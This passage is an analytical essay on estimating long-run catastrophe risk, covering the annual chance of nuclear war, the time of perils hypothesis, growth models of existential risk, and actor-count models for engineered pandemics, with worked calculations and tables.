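Hellman later tried to estimate the yearly risk by breaking a nuclear war into a chain of smaller failures, as engineers do for power stations. Blackman (2009), in *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, gives the links. Events that could start a crisis happen at a rate of 6 percent a year, a third of them lead to a major crisis, and 10 to 50 percent of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying gives

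0.06 × 0.33 × 0.10 ≈ 0.002 and 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.50 ≈ 0.01,

or between about 0.2 and 1 percent a year.

The first two links rest on very little evidence. To keep the problem manageable, Hellman considered only crises involving Cuba, using three events: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis. There is even less evidence for the third link, because no nuclear-armed state has ever used a nuclear weapon against another. In a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recalls his original range for that link as 1 to 50 percent. A lower end of 1 percent would lower the bottom of the estimate to 0.02 percent a year.

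In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) disagree about whether it is useful to put a number on the risk of nuclear war. Vinton Cerf, who helped to invent the internet's basic protocols, would rather not, because people can twist numbers and because he finds any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange unacceptable. Hellman by then preferred to estimate the risk by ruling out values that were too high or too low. He argues that 10 percent a year is too high, since the world had already gone about sixty years without a nuclear war. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because present policies could then be expected to last about a thousand years, through ten or more crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That leaves 1 percent as the nearest power of ten, with a range from about 0.3 to 3 percent.

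The upper limit is well supported, but the lower limit depends almost entirely on how dangerous 1962 was. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) puts the chance that such a crisis becomes a full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 percent. If one such crisis happens every sixty years and the chance is exactly 10 percent, the risk is 0.17 percent a year. For major crises alone to produce a risk of 1 percent a year, each would need a 60 percent chance of ending in war, which is higher than Kennedy's highest estimate. Otherwise, most of the risk would have to come from lesser crises and accidents.

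The people who managed the crisis didn't agree about the risk either. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put it at one in a hundred, and the Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, said they hadn't thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, feared he might not live to see another Saturday night. At Bundy's odds, one such crisis every sixty years would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk of nuclear war. The fact that the crisis ended without one does little to show whose estimate was right, because that outcome was nearly certain at Bundy's odds and at least as likely as not at Kennedy's.

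Rethink Priorities' 2019 post *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines several estimates and puts the yearly chance at about 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. It calls these figures "deceptively precise". One of the estimates is the historical frequency, one war with nuclear weapons in 74 years, and in that war only one side had them. The others come from three surveys of experts, predictions by forecasters with good track records, and a 2013 model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler that starts from accidents that nearly led to war. The model's median is 0.9 percent a year, but its 90 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 7 percent, a factor of 350.

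### What 77 quiet years can rule out

If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 10 percent throughout, the chance of going 77 years without one would have been about 0.03 percent. At 3 percent a year the chance is 10 percent, and at 1 percent it is 46 percent. The record therefore refutes Snow's rate of 10 percent. It also counts against a rate of 3 percent or more, which would be needed for the near certainty within a century in Hellman's essay. It doesn't refute Hellman's later estimate of 1 percent.

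The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates. Most of them were forecasts for particular periods, so the last column only indicates how weakly the record tests them.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance of 77 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey of experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2.2% | 18% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 43% |
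| Hellman, 2021 | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% | 46% |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013 | Inadvertent US–Russia war | 0.9% | 50% |
| Good Judgment forecasters, 2018 | Fatal nuclear attack by a state | 0.4% | 73% |
| Expert survey, 2008 | Nuclear wars that kill a million people | 0.39% | 74% |
| PS21 survey of experts, 2015 | NATO–Russia nuclear exchange | 0.24% | 83% |
| Expert survey, 2008 | Nuclear wars that cause human extinction | 0.011% | 99% |

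Seventy-seven quiet years are too few to distinguish between most of these rows. Someone who initially thought 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only two to one. The usual statistical standard rejects a rate if it gives the observed run less than a 5 percent chance. By that standard, the record excludes constant rates above about 3.8 percent, and excluding 1 percent would take 298 quiet years.

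The calculation doesn't need the risk to be constant, because the record limits the total risk over the period. Most of that total may have come in short bursts. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. If Kennedy's "even" was right, that crisis was about as dangerous as 69 years at 1 percent a year.

The experts in the 2008 survey (last row of the table) thought extinction by nuclear war about 35 times less likely than a nuclear war that kills a million people. Even a sound argument that nuclear war will eventually happen would not show that civilization will end that way, because a world can have a nuclear war, recover and have another.

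The years without nuclear war are also hard to interpret because only survivors can count them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers always find that their own species has survived so far, however rare survival is. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but we would find a long past behind us even if cosmic disasters typically sterilized a neighbourhood like ours every 10,000 years. For natural disasters, they avoid this problem by using the age of the Earth. If sterilizing disasters were frequent, nearly all civilizations would have arisen much earlier in the universe's history than ours did, so they estimate a limit of about one such disaster per billion years. They add that this limit doesn't cover nuclear war, which only became possible with technology.

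For nuclear war this bias is partial, because most nuclear wars would leave people who remembered them, and its size depends on how many. Suppose a world that has had a nuclear war contains a tenth as many people as a world that hasn't, and we count people across all possible histories. At 10 percent a year, only about 0.3 percent of the people alive after 77 years would live in a world that had avoided nuclear war, so that rate remains very hard to believe. At 3 percent a year, 51 percent of people would live in such a world, even though only 10 percent of histories would have avoided war, so the clean record is hardly evidence against that rate. If a war left half as many people instead of a tenth, the share at 3 percent a year would be 17 percent. Philosophers dispute whether counting people like this is the right way to reason, but even if it is, the record is still strong evidence against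 Snow's rate.

### Near misses

Counting only wars leaves out how close each year came to one. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that has so far always come up tails, and says it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge first. His example is Concorde, whose tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners. More than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Yet Concorde had no fatal crash before July 2000, so it looked like the safest plane in the world. The fatal crash that month began with a tyre failure that pierced a fuel tank.

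Nuclear weapons have come close to being used several times. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. According to a member of the crew, the captain thought a world war might already have begun and ordered his men to arm a nuclear torpedo, but someone persuaded him to stop. The same day, an American spy plane got lost and flew into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Rethink Priorities describes a 1960 incident in which a warning system detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. In 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs went through three of its four arming steps.

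Some people conclude from these stories that the world has been lucky repeatedly, while others conclude that the checks worked. Rethink Priorities notes that many of the accidental close calls ended when officers found no other sign of an attack and decided that the alarm was false. It regards this as very weak evidence for the safeguards.

The longer a list of near misses is, the less dangerous the average one on it must have been. The post refers to a list of 18 close calls caused by accidents. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of war, the low end of Kennedy's odds, the chance of avoiding war in all 18 would have been about 1 in 1,500. At 10 percent each, it would have been 15 percent, and at 1 percent each, 83 percent. One or two may still have been very dangerous, and the submarine incident is a good candidate.

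Near misses can also make the future safer, but only if the right people hear about them. Schelling says that the United States took until 1961 to learn that warheads need exceptionally secure custody against theft, accident and unauthorized use. But no American knew in 1962 that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and the story of the captain's order came out only in 2002. The Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, which American invaders would probably have faced, remained secret until 1992. So for decades American leaders could not learn from two of the most dangerous facts about the crisis. Leaders also failed to heed some warnings they did have. In 1959 President Eisenhower compared putting American missiles in Turkey to a possible Soviet deployment in Cuba, which he thought would call for military action, but the United States deployed the missiles in Turkey anyway.

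### Does one crisis make the next less likely?

The political scientist Joseph Nye, writing in The Strategist, rejects the coin-toss model because it treats each year as independent of the others. He says human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. In his view, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962. He accepts that the coin-toss model might fit a purely accidental war better.

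Nye is right about the history, but hazard rates already allow for risk that depends on past events. Learning from those events defeats the argument only if it keeps the total hazard over all future time finite, and that depends on whether the lessons last.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is normally 1 percent a year and a frightening crisis comes every sixty years. If each crisis halves the risk for only a decade, before people forget, nuclear war is still certain eventually. Starting just after a crisis, the median wait is 79 years, compared with 69 if nobody learned anything. But suppose each crisis halves the risk permanently, so that it is 1 percent for sixty years, 0.5 percent for the next sixty, and so on. The yearly risks then add up to 1.2, and the chance of never having a nuclear war is about 30 percent. The relief of 1963 is evidence that leaders learned something, but it doesn't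 show whether any reduction in risk would last.

Nye makes an arithmetic slip in presenting the argument he opposes, writing that a 1 percent chance of nuclear war in forty years "becomes 99% after 8,000 years". Since 8,000 years contain 200 forty-year periods, the chance would be about 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Reaching 99 percent would take more than 18,000 years. He also reports the abolitionists' complaint that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. The yearly risk wouldn't have to reach zero, since the total risk would be even smaller than in Garwin's example.

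A harder problem is Nye's view that people today owe future generations roughly equal chances of survival. If that means an equal risk for each generation, the risk never falls, and war is eventually certain. Nye also quotes with approval Garwin's account of a falling risk, but that would give later generations much better chances than earlier ones.

### The taboo on use

Schelling describes how a lasting fall in the risk might have come about. He gives much of the credit to a taboo that grew stronger the longer nuclear weapons went unused. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it. Two years later Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. By 1964 President Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that after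 "19 peril-filled years" using one would be a political decision of the highest order. In Schelling's view, the years of restraint had become an investment that nobody wanted to throw away.

The best evidence for the nuclear taboo is what governments spent money on. Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. That capability would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. The Soviet Union later fought a long and humiliating war in Afghanistan, and Schelling saw no public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons there.

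If he is right, the risk fell because the world changed, and the falling estimates reflect more than a count of quiet years. But he says his cases all concern possible use against an enemy without nuclear weapons, which is not the war that Snow and Hellman feared. He attributes the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union mainly to fear of retaliation, and also to the absence of a military emergency bad enough to tempt either side. For India and Pakistan, he says, there is no historical basis for predicting what would follow a limited experiment with the weapons in such an emergency.

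Schelling also says that the taboo "is not guaranteed to survive". He was confident that if Iraqi chemical weapons had devastated American forces in 1991, and the president had thought it essential to escalate beyond conventional weapons, the military would have chosen nuclear ones. He does not claim to know what would happen after the taboo was broken. The horror might renew it, or armies might find the weapons useful and begin to treat them as normal. In the second case, a single use could undo decades of falling risk.

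### The risk in the 2020s

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, reached its end date in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had signed the United Nations treaty banning the weapons when it came into force in 2021. Arsenals have nevertheless shrunk, to about 13,400 warheads worldwide in 2020, roughly a quarter of the number Hellman counted in the 1980s.

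Hellman has not become more optimistic as the number of warheads has fallen. In October 2022 he estimated that before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the world had been playing Russian roulette with a six-chambered gun about once every fifteen years, which matches his estimate of 1 percent a year. He thought that during the war the world was playing about once a year, a risk of roughly 17 percent a year and close to the rate that Snow's prediction implies. No one used a nuclear weapon in the first three years of the war, but there was a 58 percent chance of that even at the rate Hellman estimated, so those years are little evidence of whether he was right.

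## Can the yearly risk fall fast enough for lasting survival?

The main alternative to a constant hazard rate is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined intelligent life arising on many planets and discovering how to save or take lives on an enormous scale. In his account, some civilizations limit what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained the stakes of such a period by arguing that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99 percent of humanity. Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe by 2100, which he defines as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

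Lasting survival requires the risk to keep falling, because catastrophe is eventually certain if the risk stays constant at any level above zero, however low. The chance of survival also depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If a risk of 20 percent a century halves every century, humanity has a 65 percent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk falls by only 1 percent of its value each century, the chance is about one in 1.5 billion.

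### What one safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much the hypothesis matters to people who want to prevent catastrophes. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same chance of extinction, r. Humanity gets through i centuries with probability (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

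V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which counts this century and the expected future beyond it. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only the value of one century, v, whether the risk was 20 percent or 0.1 percent.

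This makes sense if catastrophe is inevitable, because a safe century only postpones it. Thorstad's result is awkward for anyone who argues both that the danger will always be high and that preventing it now is overwhelmingly important. Permanent improvements also help less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 percent a century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

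A time of perils changes the calculation, because surviving it gives access to a long and fairly safe future. If the perils last N centuries and the risk then falls to a lower constant level, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe),

where V(safe) is the value of the future once the perils are over. The first term can never exceed v, so any very large gain has to come from the second. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries, if the risk during the perils is 20 percent a century.

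| | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the perils | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| Value if later risk is 1% a century | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value if later risk is 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Value if later risk is 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The high values depend on a short time of perils and a very low risk afterward. Thorstad compares a person with a 20 percent daily chance of dying this weekend to one with the same daily chance all year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

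### Why expect the risk to fall?

Thorstad thinks people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without supporting it. In a 2022 paper he called it "probably false", but in a later version, *High risk, low reward*, he says more cautiously that it is not well supported. Many people think risk is high now because new technologies are so destructive. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

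Sagan answered that humanity might grow wiser. He wrote that if it gained only power and no wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves", which is itself a conditional inevitability argument. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why humanity would become wiser soon or how this would reduce the risk enough. He uses unity as a test case. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people merged with all the others into one global actor, it would have 20 times as many people to protect. China and India, with more than 15 percent each, would have less than seven times as many. He concludes that the global actor would care at most 20 times as much about existential risk, which is far less than the hypothesis requires.

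That calculation leaves out the dangers of disunity. A world with one government would have no rival nuclear states, so its risk of nuclear war could fall by much more than its concern for safety rose. Thorstad's complaint about missing detail is harder to answer, because nobody has shown how the world would become so united or stay that way. He also sets aside the argument that AI could end the perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks.

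Even if he is right about all this, it doesn't follow that the hazard rate is constant, because a lack of evidence that the risk will fall is not evidence that it will stay the same forever. Someone who says catastrophe is inevitable is also making a claim about the distant future, and has to defend it.

### Risk as a function of technology

The most developed argument that the risk could fall is economic. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) put more emphasis on speeding up growth, which they said typically increases the risk only if policy fails badly or if rapid progress is itself dangerous. They agreed with Thorstad that people had largely asserted the time of perils hypothesis without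 a strong defence, and tried to provide one.

The 2024 version begins with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A given level includes both dangerous knowledge, such as how to engineer a pathogen, and protective knowledge, such as how to make a vaccine. If technology always advances, the world passes through each level once. The total risk is therefore the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

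X = ∫ h(A) × (time spent per unit of A) dA.

The chance of lasting survival is e⁻ˣ, where x is the yearly hazard summed over all future years. Moving through a dangerous period twice as fast halves that period's contribution to x, provided the yearly hazard at each stage stays the same. For example, if the world faces a hazard of 1 percent a year for a century and none afterward, its chance of survival is 37 percent. If it gets through the same stages in fifty years, the chance is 61 percent. The hazard in the near future may look worse because the dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but the total hazard is lower.

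If the yearly risks add up to infinity, catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of progress does not change that, but a permanent change of pace can. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent divided by the level of technology. If the level in year n is n, the risk that year is 0.01/n and catastrophe is certain. If the level is n² instead, the risk is 0.01/n² and the world will probably avoid catastrophe.

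A permanent standstill keeps the yearly risk at its current level. If that level is above zero, the yearly risks add up to infinity and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might have been much lower then, but people would have to face the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again, and after enough repeats a catastrophe would presumably happen.

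A constant yearly risk makes catastrophe certain only over unlimited time. Suppose today's hazard is 0.01 percent a year, and technological progress would take the world through a dangerous century with a cumulative hazard of 2, followed by perfect safety. Going ahead gives a 14 percent chance of lasting survival, while standing still gives none because the yearly risk never ends. Over the next thousand years, though, standing still gives a 90 percent chance of survival and going ahead still gives 14 percent. Two people who agree on these numbers could therefore choose differently, with one standing still to protect the next thirty generations and the other going ahead for the sake of all future generations.

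The standstill argument also requires everything relevant to the risk to stop changing. If new weapons were halted but diplomats kept improving relations between nuclear states, the risk could keep falling. Critics of the argument often assume either that such improvements would continue or that existing technology carries almost no risk of extinction. But even a tiny risk, if it stayed constant, would make catastrophe certain eventually, though it would take a very long time.

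### State risk and transition risk

The model so far contains only state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, as when scientists run an experiment that nobody has tried before. Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to AI. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the risk of each step unchanged. During a pause, transition risk stops but state risk continues.

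How speed affects transition risk depends on whether dangerous steps are worse when they happen close together. If they aren't, ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe leave about a 90 percent chance of survival, whether people run them over ten years or a hundred. The economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model works this way. If rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk. Transition risk is lowest if people never run the experiments, so a standstill looks attractive to those who think mainly about that risk.

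Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk, in which case a middle speed can be best. Suppose the world has to take 100 technological steps to reach safety. Existing dangers add 0.4 percent of risk a year, and new steps add 0.1 percent times the square of the number taken that year.

| Steps a year | Years needed | Total risk | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never arrives | infinite | 0% |
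| ½ | 200 | 0.85 | 43% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.5 | 61% |

The 2025 version makes this trade-off explicit. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that transition risk can make the safest growth rate finite, but that any state risk keeps that rate above zero. The newsletter goes further, advising executives that people should express caution by steering rather than braking. But in the table, a world taking four steps a year would be safer if it slowed to two.

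Delay is also more useful if people use the time to reduce the risk. Gan models an AI developer that can use computing power for safety research before resuming development. In one calibrated scenario, such a delay reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

### Buying safety

Moving quickly through the dangerous technologies helps only if the period after them is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to be, because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, which rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air. They call this inverted U an environmental Kuznets curve.

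In the 2024 model, technology sets the most that a society could consume, and a planner decides what fraction, x, it actually consumes. The rest goes on safety, either through direct spending or through bans on profitable but risky activities. The hazard is proportional to

Aᵅxᵝ, with β greater than α and both above zero.

If society spends nothing on safety, x stays at 1 and the hazard grows with technology. If β is greater than α, society can always lower the risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the hazard if consumption doubles too. If consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard falls to 2 × ¼, or half, of its earlier level.

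The planner weighs the benefit of consuming a little more against the added chance of losing everything. Early on, people are poor and extra consumption is very valuable, so the planner accepts a rising risk. Later, extra consumption is worth less and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption for safety. Consumption still rises, but more slowly than technology improves.

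Whether the risk then falls fast enough depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total welfare approaches a ceiling. The model has three outcomes:

- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, as in Garwin's example, so the total risk is finite and lasting survival is possible.
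- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. It approaches zero, but catastrophe is certain.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero, and catastrophe is again certain.

Most economists' estimates are above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their simulation. They set the present risk at 0.1 percent a year and assume 2 percent annual growth. The risk rises for about 25 more years, then falls, and the chance of lasting survival from today is about 65 percent. The planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, so a catastrophe a century away counts about a seventh as much as one today. Lasting survival is therefore possible even if the planner cares fairly little about distant generations.

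With these numbers, however, the yearly risk eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. Roughly nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise the chance of lasting survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Technology also has to keep growing fast. If it grew in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, lasting survival would be possible only if the power were greater than five.

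The evidence that societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer is encouraging but limited. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that economic models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with data. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that nobody appears to have spent anything on preventing human extinction 300 years ago, while Ord estimated that direct spending was about $100 million a year by 2020. But the mathematical result holds only if people's preferences follow the same pattern at levels of wealth no one has experienced, and if β stays above α forever. If β doesn't stay above α, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls toward zero.

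### When policy doesn't respond

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own optimistic conclusion. Suppose protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology, and the hazard at time t is

h(t) = A(t)/(1 + t)².

If technology grows like (1 + t)ᵏ, the hazard is (1 + t)ᵏ⁻². The total risk is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

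| k | Total risk | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | infinite | 0% |
| 1.5 | infinite | 0% |

At k = 1, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t), the same as in Laplace's urn. At k = 1.5, the hazard still falls toward zero, but too slowly for lasting survival. A lower starting hazard would improve the odds for k below 1, but the boundary would stay at k = 1. In this model, speeding up technology can make an avoidable catastrophe certain. A technological standstill (k = 0) gives the best odds in the table because protections keep improving even when technology does not advance.

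So the dispute is largely about whether policy will respond to danger. Thorstad doubts that it will, because safety benefits everyone while each country pays for its own measures. Even the largest countries bear only part of the global risk, and each would prefer that others do the work. Politicians face short election cycles, and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. Competing governments don't behave much like a single planner who balances the world's costs and benefits.

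Thorstad also objected to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner alone, in which the risk grew with consumption. Most people who worry about extinction fear engineered pathogens or misaligned AI, which are dangers that come from technology rather than consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this criticism, and in it the hazard does rise directly with technology. But safety technologies can themselves be dangerous. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. If enough protective technologies are like this, society may not be able to keep lowering the risk by spending on safety, as the assumption about β and α requires. Aschenbrenner had already conceded in the earlier work that averting catastrophe might be impossible if the risk grew strongly with the size of the economy and research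 brought rapidly diminishing returns.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion weakens if policy is far from optimal. They argue only that a policy failure must be severe and lasting before slowing technology across the board reduces the total risk. They also don't treat their result as a case against regulation, since growth in their model makes the world safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

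### Independent copies

The risk can also fall because there are more copies of the thing that has to survive. Eubanks's data owner, who adds a backup drive every year, illustrates this. Each drive has an even chance of failing in any year, so the chance of keeping the data for ever is

½ × ¾ × ⅞ × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

The drives never become more reliable, so the risk falls only because their number grows. They must also fail independently, because any constant danger they share makes losing the data certain eventually.

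Sagan thought every surviving civilization would have to settle other worlds for this kind of reason. Suppose each settlement has a 10 percent chance of dying out in a century, independently of the others, and that survivors resettle any that are lost. With ten settlements, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is one in ten billion. But if the number stays at ten, that risk never falls, and eventually all ten will fail in the same century. For lasting survival, the number of settlements has to keep growing, though it can grow very slowly. Adding one settlement each time the elapsed time grows tenfold is just too slow, but adding two is enough.

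A shared danger of 1 percent a century would undo nearly all of this. Two settlements would face a total risk of about 2 percent a century, half of it from the chance that both fail by coincidence. A third settlement would lower the total to about 1.1 percent, but adding more could never bring it below 1 percent.

The protection from settling other planets therefore depends on which dangers the settlements share. An asteroid that hits Earth won't also hit Mars, but Ord estimates the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand and the risk from all causes by 2100 at one in six, so removing the natural risk entirely would hardly change the total. Thorstad doubts that Martian colonists would stop a superintelligent machine that already controlled Earth, and thinks terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth could probably get their pathogen to another planet too. Some writers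 also argue that settling space would create new risks, including military conflict between settlements.

Ćirković is more hopeful about settlements around different stars. If nothing can travel faster than light, people many light years apart might have years to prepare before a disaster reached them. Thorstad accepts that this could protect very distant descendants, but such settlements are probably many millennia in the future, and civilization has to survive until then. Distance would also give little protection against a danger that every settlement shared, such as a flaw in a technology they all used.

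The same test applies to refuges on Earth. A sealed shelter with its own food and air might outlast a pandemic that killed everyone outside, if nobody inside was already infected and the survivors could rebuild. If ten such shelters share a design, get their supplies from the same place or open their doors at the same time, they give much less protection than ten independent ones. More shelters would help against a local accident in one of them, but not against an attacker who could find and destroy them all.

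Eubanks contrasts this strategy of being many with the strategy of being smart. Under natural selection, life persists because organisms are so numerous and varied that some survive when conditions change. A single civilization can't learn by trial and error from its own extinction, so it has to keep getting better at predicting what could destroy it.

### How much depends on the assumed shape

In a 2026 paper, Sepulveda-Jimenez compares three models of the risk that civilization collapses unrecoverably within 1,000 years. The first assumes a time of perils. In the second, civilization moves between conditions and can collapse by several competing routes. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. The paper combines the models with forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from a forecasting tournament and with an estimate of natural risk based on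 humanity's long survival.

The median chance of collapse over a thousand years ranges from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, depending on the model. As constant yearly risks, those figures differ by a factor of nearly 70. The range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and almost all of it comes from the choice of model. Sepulveda-Jimenez therefore recommends reading any single long-term estimate as a statement of the modeller's assumptions rather than a measurement. The tournament forecasts cover less than a tenth of the thousand years, so the hazard after 2100 has to come from the model.

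## Does the danger grow with the number of people able to cause it?

The growth models treat the hazard rate as a single rate for the whole world, set by technology and policy. Another approach is to count the actors who could cause a catastrophe and estimate how likely each is to do it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applies this approach to engineered pandemics, which he considers a more urgent danger than superintelligent machines.

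Suppose the world contains E capable actors, meaning people, groups or states that could end civilization, whether or not they want to. Each has the same small chance P of doing so in any year, and they act independently. The chance that nobody does it in a given year is 1 − P multiplied by itself E times, so the chance of surviving y years is

(1 − P)ᴱʸ.

Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median wait, ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median wait is about 0.7/(EP). The hazard rate is roughly EP, and doubling the number of actors halves the wait.

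Sotos sets E at roughly 180,000, the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques from 2008 through 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization, the median wait would be 3.8 years. If a million people each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year, it would be about 700 years.

Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already used similar reasoning to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. He argues that every species able to travel in space will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills the whole species. A constant EP could empty a galaxy this way, because half of the remaining civilizations would die out in each median wait, leaving only about one in 10²⁴ after eighty waits.

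These are illustrations, and nobody has measured P. Sotos picked one in a million as a round number. He says it is probably too low, but he also calls this part of the paper "necessarily speculative". If the 3.8-year figure had been right at the end of 2015, civilization would have had about a 14 percent chance of lasting to the end of 2026, so its survival is evidence against the figure but does not refute it.

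Other estimates are far lower. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the chance that biological weapons cause human extinction in three ways. The first uses the 2008 survey of experts, whose median answer was a 2 percent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100.

The second estimate extrapolates from past terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons, in which attacks that kill ten times as many people are about three times rarer. If that pattern held, one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and guess that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction.

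The third estimate starts from a risk assessment of research on dangerous pathogens and assumes that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. The table shows what P would have to be for each estimate if 180,000 people contributed equally to the risk.

| Basis of estimate | Risk per year | P for each actor | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
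| Sotos's illustration | 16% | 1 in a million | 3.8 years |
| Expert survey, 2008 | 0.022% | 1 in 820 million | 3,200 years |
| Past terrorist attacks | 0.00014% | 1 in 130 billion | 500,000 years |
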